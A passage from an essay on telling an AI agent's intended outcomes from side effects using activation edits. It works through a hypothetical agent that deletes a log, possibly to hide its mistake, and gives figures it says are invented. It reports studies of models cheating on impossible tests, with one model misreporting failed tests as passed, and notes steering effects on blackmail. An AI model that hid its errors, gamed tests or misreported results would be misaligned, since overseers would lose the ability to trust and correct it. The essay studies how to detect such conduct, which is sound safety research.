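The edits also pushed towards differences in value larger than any map could produce. The agent can always undo a bad move by stepping back, so two valid moves can never differ by more than 2 in the number of steps that remain. The target difference was 4 steps in GPT-OSS-20B and 12.5 in the Qwen models. The success of these edits is therefore weak evidence about how the network responds to ordinary differences.

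Luo and colleagues accept that their linear edits don't fully explain how value moves through the network. They also point out that they studied only three models and two tasks, and that in WebShop they could edit choices between products but not searches.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues used a different measure. They divided regret, the amount by which an agent's choice falls short, into a part caused by choosing badly given what the agent believes and a part caused by not knowing enough.

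Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to being at square A and 50% to being at square B. Moving up is worth 10 at A and 0 at B, moving left is worth 0 at A and 10 at B, and moving right is worth 6 at both. Moving up or left is therefore worth 5 on average. If the agent moves up, the belief-action gap is 1, because the best move it could have chosen without more information is worth 6. The value of perfect information is 4, because an agent given its true position could always get 10 instead of 6. The total regret is 1 + 4 = 5.

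In general, for a state s, an action a and the action taken a*, with averages over the states the agent might be in,

belief-action gap = max over a of average value(s, a) − average value(s, a*),

value of information = average of max over a of value(s, a) − max over a of average value(s, a).

Okcu and colleagues estimated these quantities for 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its state, and they fitted the values to the agent's own moves. When they made the agent answer without reasoning first, the average belief-action gap was 0.467 and the value of information was 0.214. After the agent wrote out its reasoning, the gap was 0.268 and the value of information was 0.314. They conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though those beliefs had become less precise.

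That conclusion relies heavily on the fitted values. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. A poor model of what an agent values will make many of its moves look inconsistent, so part of the fall in the gap may only reflect a better fit. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. They describe the values as inferred preferences, not the agent's true values.

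The estimated uncertainty may also be the probe's rather than the agent's, because the agent could see the whole grid. The probe found the agent's exact position in 34.8% of new states before the agent reasoned and 13.1% afterwards. In a set of 15 states, the agent correctly answered every question about which neighbouring squares were blocked, while the probe made mistakes.

The most direct evidence of a gap between prediction and choice comes from just three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. Each time, when Okcu and colleagues asked separately, the model correctly said the way was blocked, but it may have worked that out only because they asked.

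### Changing the reasoning and the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to redirect the agent. For each of 396 pairs of decisions that had led to different moves, they added the start of the reasoning from one decision to the prompt from the other, then made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the copied reasoning had originally led to, depending on how much was copied, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the prompt.

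Copying the first tenth of the reasoning was enough. Early reasoning mostly describes the grid, so the model may have taken the other run's position as its own and worked out a move from there. In that case, the copying would have changed how the model represented its current situation. Longer extracts may simply have contained the decision.

Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct also often changed its preferred move. It did so every time when the original move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. The model was clearly using the text, but reading the answer there is very different from predicting a consequence.

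Okcu and colleagues also edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, which was much less effective. A direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing only a few dimensions with those from another run never produced the intended move, but replacing the whole state of those tokens did so in 20.8% of cases at the best layer they tried.

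The researchers may have edited the wrong place. They chose it because a probe there could read how settled the choice was, but that differs from which move the agent preferred or what it expected to happen. The network could also still draw on the earlier reasoning, which was often more than a thousand tokens long. The researchers had no direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the network doesn't use the information. Luo and colleagues did change decisions in the same model, using a different edit at the end of the prompt. The failure at this site is therefore poor evidence that the model's moves don't depend on value.

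### Removing a forecast of success

On math problems, value can be defined as a language model's chance of reaching the right answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict this chance from a layer's activations, then kept only the activations that the probes weighted most heavily. Less than 1% of the activations predicted success about as well as all of them. They call these value neurons.

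They set the top 1% to zero in a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on mathematics, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting a random 1% to zero instead left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. For one layer, they also tested factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

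The value neurons matter for solving these problems, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them as a forecast. Removing numbers that the network needs for any other purpose would also lower its accuracy. In layer 3, removing 1% of the numbers, chosen by a general ranking of importance that doesn't consider value, cut accuracy to 48.2%. Factual recall is also an imperfect comparison because its answers are usually short, while errors can build up over a long calculation.

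Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They note that the value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations in the residual stream, and that probes trained on other answers might select different neurons. Researchers could test choice better by offering the model two ways to solve a problem, raising the value it predicts for one, and measuring whether it picks that one more often.

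### Copying a board or changing a field

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, patched whole game positions into small language models trained by reinforcement learning to make good moves in noughts and crosses. They used 100 pairs of boards that differed slightly but had different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, replacing the activations at the answer position with those from the other board made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It chose that move in 10 pairs without a patch and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board.

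The controls show that the patch carried information specific to the other board. But patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so the patch worked only near the end of the network, where it may have copied the chosen move itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model chose the move because of where it would lead. Nagar and Tan also found that probes could perfectly separate impossible boards from possible ones, although the model played ordinary moves on both.

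Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, changed information in the prompt instead. The agent has to choose one of six responses, and one field in its prompt, such as a reason or a prohibition, determines which is right. The agent's action is bound to that field if the action changes when the field does and stays the same when irrelevant details change. The score is the share of relevant changes after which the agent responds correctly, minus the share of irrelevant changes after which it unnecessarily changes its response.

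In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the decisive field from the prompt lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. In another test, two newer models reached 100% accuracy with the decisive field alone and 20.8% with the best prompt that lacked it. But that field contained a code for the right action, so the models only had to copy it. Jia uses "causal" only for the effect of changing the prompt and makes no claim about what happens inside the network. The scoring method would still be useful for testing an edit inside the network, because it penalises an edit that changes all of the agent's choices.

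### Steering a frontier model's preferences

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the leading models. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and made a steering direction for each emotion from the model's average activations on its stories.

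They also gave the model pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. They then steered only the tokens describing half of the activities and asked again. The direction for "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the direction for "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities start with equal scores, raising one by 212 points means the model would choose it in about 77% of comparisons between them, and lowering it by 303 means the model would choose it in about 15%.

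Across 35 emotions, a direction's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well its natural strength had predicted the model's preferences. This is good evidence that the model's stated choices depend on something these directions change. Editing only one option's tokens would also work for a guarantee edit, because it leaves the other option alone.

But the experiment changed how attractive an activity seemed, which is closer to devaluation than to changing a predicted outcome. The edits were also half the typical size of the activations, and the model only had to state preferences, not act on them. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion directions also affect blackmail and cheating.

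### When a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how steering affects cheating in smaller open-weight models. They built a steering direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday work such as tuning a piano, none of which involved cheating. They gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the tests.

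On one task, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the "going badly" direction, scaled to a quarter of the typical activation size, cut this rate to 39%, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. Subtracting a direction for desperation cut it to 64%, and subtracting one for nostalgia cut it to 83%. On another task, where the model normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the "going badly" direction raised the rate to 87%.

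At these strengths, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible. With the direction subtracted, it kept submitting honest attempts for longer, but the experiment doesn't show which predicted outcome, if any, changed. The edits were about ten times as large as the natural rise along this direction before the model cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore think that natural changes along it explain only part of the cheating.

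The name of a steering direction can also be misleading. When the researchers split their direction into a part shared with emotions and a remainder, the emotional part cut cheating to 33% and the remainder only to 70%, at equal strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors: One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits* (2026) reports that five directions for different traits all affected a general tendency to act independently.

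The strongest edit came closest to a guarantee edit, apparently by accident. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the direction at half the typical activation size, cheating stopped completely. But in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly wrote that the test had passed just after reading that it had failed. An agent that cheats to pass a test has no reason to cheat if it thinks it has already passed, so we would expect the cheating to stop if passing was the aim. However, the edit also lowered the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge, and may have disrupted the cheating in other ways. A cleaner test would change only the prediction that the honest solution will pass, and check that the model still reads other test results correctly.

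## Telling an intended result from a side effect: a worked test

A full test of the log-file agent begins with two written claims about why it deletes the log instead of leaving it and pausing the overnight job. The first is that it does so to free disk space. The second is that it does so to erase the record of its mistake. Either, both or neither could be true.

Suppose an engineer has found where the network predicts each outcome and can change one prediction without changing the other. The engineer saves the server's state just before the agent starts to consider deleting anything, then runs the agent from that point 200 times without an edit and 200 times with each of four edits. One of these, the control, changes an unrelated prediction (how many people will log in the next morning) and disturbs the network's output about as much as the other edits do. All the figures are invented.

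| Edit | Runs in which the agent deleted the log | Rate | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 of 200 | 60% | |
| Deletion won't erase the record | 116 of 200 | 58% | 2, give or take 10 |
| Deletion won't free disk space | 28 of 200 | 14% | 46, give or take 8 |
| The space will be free even if the log stays | 22 of 200 | 11% | 49, give or take 8 |
| Control edit | 114 of 200 | 57% | 3, give or take 10 |

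The margins give 95% confidence intervals. For two rates p and q, each from n runs,

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

For the removal of the predicted disk space, the two terms are 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.0012 and 0.14 × 0.86 / 200 = 0.0006. The square root of their sum is 0.042, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.083, or about 8 points, so the fall is probably between 38 and 54 points. Compared with the control edit, deletion still fell by 43 points, give or take 8. The results of the guarantee edit agree with those of the removal edit, so there is good evidence that the agent deleted the log at least partly for the space. However, all the runs start from the same night, so the intervals don't measure how much the rates would vary on another server or with another prompt.

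The result for the erased record is much less informative, because its interval runs from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 12. A fall of 12 points would mean that one deletion in five depended on the predicted erasure, which a company would want to know. The average may also mask a few bad runs. If the agent deleted the log to hide its mistake in 4 of the 120 runs, and to free space in the other 116, a perfect edit would lower the rate by only 2 points.

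Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, reducing it to 3 points would take about 2,100 runs per condition. It takes less compute to save the agent's state at many moments when it is about to choose, then compute the log-odds of deletion with and without the edit at each one. This removes the randomness of the final choice and shows where the edit has the largest effect.

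More data won't help if the edit never changed the prediction, so the engineer should try the same edit on an agent instructed to destroy the record. If deletion falls sharply for that agent but hardly at all under the original instructions, the small effect is evidence that the erasure mattered little.

### Why the direction matters

Editing a predicted outcome can change an action because the outcome counted against the action. Suppose the agent values the log and deletes it reluctantly. In the log-odds of deletion, freeing disk space adds 2.2, losing the record subtracts 0.8, and everything else subtracts 1.0. The total is 0.4, which gives a deletion rate of 60%. If an edit stops the network from predicting the loss, the total rises to 1.2 and the rate to 77%.

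With 200 runs per condition, the 17-point rise is clearly different from zero. It indicates that the agent wanted to keep the record, because removing a disliked side effect makes an action more likely, while removing an intended outcome makes it less likely. A report that said only that the edit "significantly affected deletion" would be true, but a careless reader might conclude from it that the agent wanted the record gone.

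The guarantee edit also makes deletion more likely, because if the record will be lost whatever the agent does, leaving the log alone no longer saves it. The behavioural definition from Ward and colleagues counts any change in the agent's policy as a sign of intent, which works for a perfectly optimal agent. But a language model chooses actions probabilistically, and a drawback can shift the probabilities without being something the model aims for. A researcher applying the definition to a network should therefore require the probability of the action to fall.

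An effect near zero can also result from two opposite effects that cancel out. The missing record might protect the agent from blame but also deprive the team of information it needs to repair the customer data. If the agent cares equally about both, editing its prediction of whether the record will survive won't change its behavior. The engineer can distinguish the two effects by separately editing the agent's predictions of whether anyone will learn of the mistake and whether the team will be able to repair the data.

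### How far the edit should spread

Philosophers have long used a similar test on people. In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett compares two bomber pilots who expect to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber needs the deaths to lower the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a factory, and the deaths are a by-product. Bennett would ask each pilot whether he would have been "less likely to go through with the raid" if he had believed no civilians would die. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no.

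But the answers depend on what else each pilot is supposed to believe, and Bennett finds three versions of the question. They correspond to three edits that someone might make to the log-file agent:

- **Only the one belief changes.** The terror bomber thinks nobody will die but morale will still collapse, so he flies anyway. Likewise, if the network predicts that the record will survive but still predicts that nobody will discover the mistake, even an agent that wants to hide its mistake will delete the log.
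- **Everything connected with the belief changes.** The tactical bomber reasons that if nobody dies, his bombs must have missed the factory, so he stays at home. Likewise, the network may infer that if the record survives, the deletion must have failed and the disk is still full. An agent that wants only space will then stop.
- **Only the results change.** The terror bomber no longer expects morale to fall, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory. Now only the terror bomber calls off his raid. The matching edit makes the network predict that the mistake will come to light, while it still predicts that deletion frees the space.

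The third version separates a means from a side effect. It also answers an objection to the counterfactual test that Markoc reports in a thesis on the ethics of intended harm. Several philosophers reject the test because a terror bomber would be delighted to win the war without killing anyone, and so would seem not to intend the deaths. That conclusion follows only if the bomber supposes that morale will collapse even without the deaths.

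How far an edit spreads through a network depends partly on where the engineer makes it. If the network has already computed that nobody will discover the mistake, an edit at a later layer may leave that conclusion in place, and the test will miss the intention. After the edit, the engineer should use probes to check that the predicted chance of discovery has risen and the predicted disk space has not changed. If the chance of discovery stays the same, the edit belongs at an earlier layer.

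The first version of Bennett's question, which holds the results fixed, distinguishes an end from a means. Someone who wanted the civilians dead for its own sake would call off a raid that wouldn't kill them, even if morale were certain to collapse. The log-file agent probably wants disk space so that the overnight job can finish. Suppose the network predicts that deleting the log won't free any space, but that the job will finish if and only if the log is deleted. An agent that wanted space as a means should still delete the log.

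### What the patterns mean

The table applies to one outcome at a time. "Unchanged" means that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. The engineer should decide before the runs how large an effect must be to matter.

| Reading of the outcome | Removal edit | Guarantee edit | Evidence that supports this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Action less likely | Action less likely | The removal edit still works when the outcome's later results stay in place |
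| Means | Action less likely | Action less likely, or unchanged if the outcome is useful only with others | The removal edit stops working when the later results stay in place |
| Cost | Action more likely | Action more likely | The control edit doesn't cause the same rise |
| Irrelevant effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same edit changes the action of an agent told to care about the outcome |
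| Habit | Unchanged for every outcome tried | Unchanged for every outcome tried | The action continues when several predicted benefits disappear together |
| Inconclusive | Any result | Any result | The prediction didn't change, the control edit did the same, or the interval is too wide |

In the invented figures, most of the deletions stopped when the network no longer predicted that they would free disk space, so habit can't explain them. The engineer can find out whether disk space is an end or a means by holding the success of the overnight job fixed. The erased record could be an irrelevant side effect, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 10 points and no guarantee edit.

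### When two outcomes are too close to edit apart

Bennett believes that applying the counterfactual test strictly leads to absurd results. In one example, a politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. The politician knows that the union will never recover, but would have done the same if it could recover in January. By the test, the politician intended only that the union be in disorder for a month. That sounds reasonable, but the same argument implies that the terror bomber didn't intend the civilians' deaths. He intended only that their bodies be lifeless until the war ends, because that was all he needed.

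The same explanation could apply to the log-file agent. If somebody reviews the server at nine in the morning, an agent hiding its mistake needs the record to be missing only until the review is over. Whether the log returns that afternoon may not matter to it. In that case, editing its prediction that the record will be lost permanently would not change its behavior, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent wasn't hiding anything.

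Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the killing is a means, because something has to make the civilians look dead and the bomber chooses to do that by killing them. But Delaney accepts that this reply fails for a harder case from the philosopher Mark Johnston. An enemy in a fortress can see only screens that report nuclear explosions over towns, and will surrender on seeing such a report. The deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, which the explosions produce, yet it seems odd to call the deaths a mere side effect.

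Delaney suggests treating two intentions in such cases as one, or as inseparable, when their objects are too close together, but admits that nobody has defined "too close" precisely. This difficulty matters to moral philosophers because of the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* finds no clear resolution. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem* (2021) tries to answer the objection but says that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the problem remains unsolved.

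Bennett discusses Gilbert Harman's suggestion that the test can make intentions look more finely divided than they are. If a person doesn't distinguish between two results, there may be no fact about which one they intended. Bennett replies that this makes little difference, since hearing the test question is enough to make someone think of the distinction. Researchers can avoid that problem with a network, because they can edit the consequence it predicts without asking it anything.

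Researchers can also test directly whether the network distinguishes making the record unavailable from destroying it. They could collect runs in which a deleted log returns at noon and runs in which it never returns, then see whether a probe can tell them apart before the agent acts. If it can, researchers can edit each prediction separately. If a thorough search finds no difference, they should report that the agent acted to make the record unavailable, and that its network showed no sign of distinguishing this from destroying it. Changing one prediction without the other would then put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so its response would be weak evidence of what the agent intends.

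This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because a network that distinguishes the two could still have Bennett's narrow intention. Leaving the problem unsolved may be harmless for an investigation, since the company needs to respond the same way to an agent that hid the record until the review was over as to one that wanted it gone for good. The investigation should therefore test the broader outcome, that nobody finds the record in time.

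The disk space and the record are harder to separate, because deleting a file nearly always affects both. In the invented figures, one edit lowered deletion by 2 points and the other by 46, so they can't be the same edit. If the effects had been equal, the engineer should have suspected they were the same, and could have tested other actions. Moving the log to another disk frees the space and keeps the record, while overwriting the error in the log erases the record and frees almost nothing. An agent's choice between these actions shows which outcome it favours, even when no edit can separate the predictions.

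### When either reason would have been enough

Suppose Larry goes to the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which the barber sells. Either desire could be his reason for going, but he goes only because he wants the haircut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses this example to explain a challenge from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how anyone can tell the reason a person acted on from the reasons that were merely available. Davidson answered that the real reason caused the action, and editing a prediction relies on the same idea.

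The answer is harder to apply when both reasons cause the deletion and either alone would be enough. Suppose the predicted disk space and the predicted erasure each add 3 to the log-odds of deletion, and everything else subtracts 1. The total is 5, so the agent deletes the log in 99% of runs. Removing either prediction alone leaves a total of 2 and a rate of 88%, so deletion is still the most likely action. Removing both gives −1 and a rate of 27%. The researcher therefore has to edit both predictions together to change the most likely action, as with the charity donor's minimal sets of reasons.

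The counterfactual test in Kamm's *Intention and Genocide* (2025) asks whether the absence of the outcome would give the agent *some* reason not to act, even if other reasons would still lead it to act. Someone who would act anyway may therefore still have intended the outcome. Kamm notes that outsiders can rarely observe a state's reasons separately from its actions, unless there are records of how it made its decisions. For a network, log-odds provide some of this missing information, because the log-odds of an action can fall even when the network still chooses it.

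In this invented example, the agent deletes the log in 60% of runs, so it is close to undecided and any added reason should noticeably change how often it deletes. Removing the freed space from the agent's prediction lowered the log-odds of deletion by 2.2, and removing the erasure lowered them by 0.08, give or take 0.40. If reasons simply add up, the erasure contributed at most about a fifth as much as the space.

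The agent's reasons may interact: it might consider hiding its mistake only when it has no better reason to delete the log. The 28 deletions that continued without the predicted disk space are therefore the ones to examine. If applying both edits together lowers the rate from 14% to nearly zero, the agent made most of these deletions to hide its mistake. If the rate stays near 14%, they came from habit, some other reason, or runs in which the disk-space edit failed.

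A second method rules out one reason as the explanation for a choice by offering an alternative that serves that reason equally well. Kamm describes a state that switches from one military strategy to another that is no more effective but also destroys an ethnic group. Military advantage can't explain the switch, so the destruction must have been an aim alongside the military one. For the log-file agent, the engineer could offer another file of the same size that is just as safe to delete. If the agent still prefers to delete the log, and the preference disappears when the network predicts that the record will survive, the agent wanted the record gone.

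### The right effect by the wrong route

A prediction can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he didn't let go intentionally.

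The counterfactual test gets this wrong, because he would have held on without the belief. A trained refusal in a language model can be a similar case. Suppose the agent sometimes refuses to delete the log, and refuses less often when the network doesn't predict the loss of the record. It may refuse in order to protect the record. Or its training may have linked any prediction of lost data to the words of a refusal, regardless of what refusing would achieve. Similarly, the explosive's name may have triggered GPT-4's refusal in the C-4 example.

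A guarantee edit helps somewhat. The engineer could make the network predict that a scheduled clean-up will destroy the log at midnight even if the agent refuses. By that prediction, refusing wouldn't protect the log, so an agent that cared about preserving it would have less reason to refuse, while an agent refusing from trained reflex would keep refusing. However, an agent might also keep refusing because it objects to being the one who destroys evidence, even if the evidence will be destroyed anyway.

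Some philosophers handle the climber case by requiring an intentional action to be sensitive to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action explains that the unnerved climber would loosen his grip the same way even if the rope were sticky or a safety latch held it to his hips. A climber who meant to drop his companion would adjust. The engineer can give the agent similar obstacles. If the network predicts that a copy will remain in a second folder, an agent that intends to erase the record should delete both files. If the log is locked, it should look for another way to erase it. An agent that issues the same command regardless is more like the unnerved climber.

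Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's view that nobody can fully specify the right sort of causal route. He compares the problem to a medicine's side effects, which differ from its other effects only in being unwanted, not in any physical property. Similarly, a network's activations may not contain anything that marks a route as the wrong one. This is a good reason to doubt that any list of checks will be complete. But an investigator can rule out a trained refusal or a direct push towards one word without a general definition of intention, and a result that passes several such checks is better evidence than an unchecked one.

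A choice may also depend on an expected outcome without aiming at it. Markoc borrows an example from Kamm about someone who gives a party knowing that grateful friends will help clean up. The host wouldn't give the party without their help, but doesn't give it in order to get that help. Markoc therefore treats passing the counterfactual test as necessary for intention but not sufficient.

Suppose the server automatically restores a deleted log whenever a copy survives. An agent that wants only disk space will then delete the log only if it predicts that the record will be gone everywhere, since otherwise the disk will soon fill up again. The removal edit makes deletion less likely, just as it would if the agent were hiding something. The erasure would also count as intended under Ward and colleagues' definition, because leaving the log alone becomes as good as deleting it if both the space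 and the erasure are guaranteed, but not if only one of them is.

Kamm would ask whether the agent would do anything *extra* to erase the log. The engineer can let the agent delete the log, then tell it that a copy has survived and give it a safe, easy command to remove the copy. If the agent lets the log return, it was relying on the erasure without pursuing it. If it removes the copy, it intends the erasure at least as a means. To find out whether it is hiding its mistake, the engineer should switch off the automatic restoration and repeat the test.

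### When the reason lies in the past

An outcome can explain why an agent has a behaviour even if the agent no longer predicts that outcome when it acts. The clearest example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It had learned to run right because doing so used to lead to the coin.

The log-file agent could have a worse version of this history. Suppose its training rewarded finished jobs unless a grader found errors in the logs. Runs in which the agent happened to delete a log would have scored well, and deletion could have become routine. Editing the predicted erasure would then not change whether the agent deletes the log. The test would correctly find that the agent did not delete this log to hide this mistake, even though it learned to delete logs because doing so hid mistakes from the grader during training.

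The test is valid here because it concerns the agent's reasons for one choice, but the result shouldn't reassure the engineers. Such a routine would probably be easier to block than a flexible plan, because the agent wouldn't look for another way to hide the error. The agent would also destroy logs that contain no errors, which is one way to recognise a routine. If the developer has saved earlier versions of the network, the engineers could repeat the edit on those. An effect that is large early in training and later disappears would suggest that a choice made for its outcome had become a habit, as happened with the mice that trained for longer.

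An agent can also decide on an action earlier in the same run. It may decide at midnight to delete the log, write the command into its plan, and carry out the plan at two in the morning without considering the consequences again. Changing any predicted consequence at two would then not affect the deletion, even though the agent had a reason for it at midnight. The engineer in the worked test therefore started every run before the agent had considered deleting anything.

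### A checklist for someone else's result

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on double effect describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Delaney uses the term "backsolving" for deciding first whether an act was permissible and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to match. An investigator who already distrusts an agent, or who built it, could easily do the same with an ambiguous set of edits. So the first thing to check is whether the researchers wrote down their claim, and how they would interpret each possible result, before the runs.

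1. **The claim.** It should name the action, the alternative and the outcome, and say whether the edit should make the action more or less likely.
2. **The prediction.** The probe should have worked in cases where the agent's plan and the outcome came apart. Otherwise the researchers may have edited the plan.
3. **The timing.** The edit should come before the agent settles on an action, and the count should use its first choice, before it sees any results.
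4. **The change.** Ask in what share of the runs the prediction really changed. If nobody measured this, an unchanged action means nothing.
5. **The spread.** Predictions that follow from the edited one should have changed with it. The action's other effects should not have.
6. **The controls.** Look for many control edits that disturb the output equally, and for a goal-reversal check.
7. **Both edits.** Removal and guarantee should agree. If they don't, the researchers need an explanation, such as an outcome that is useful only in combination, and a further test of it.
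8. **The uncertainty.** Find the largest effect that the interval still allows, and count the different situations as well as the runs. Two thousand runs of one prompt are still one prompt.
9. **A finding of no effect.** The same edit should have worked on an agent that was told to care about the outcome, and the researchers should have tried removing the likely reasons together.
10. **The wording.** "The agent's choice depended on this prediction" is a weaker claim than "the agent acted in order to bring this about". The stronger one needs the right direction of effect, and evidence that the agent adapts when something stands between it and the outcome.
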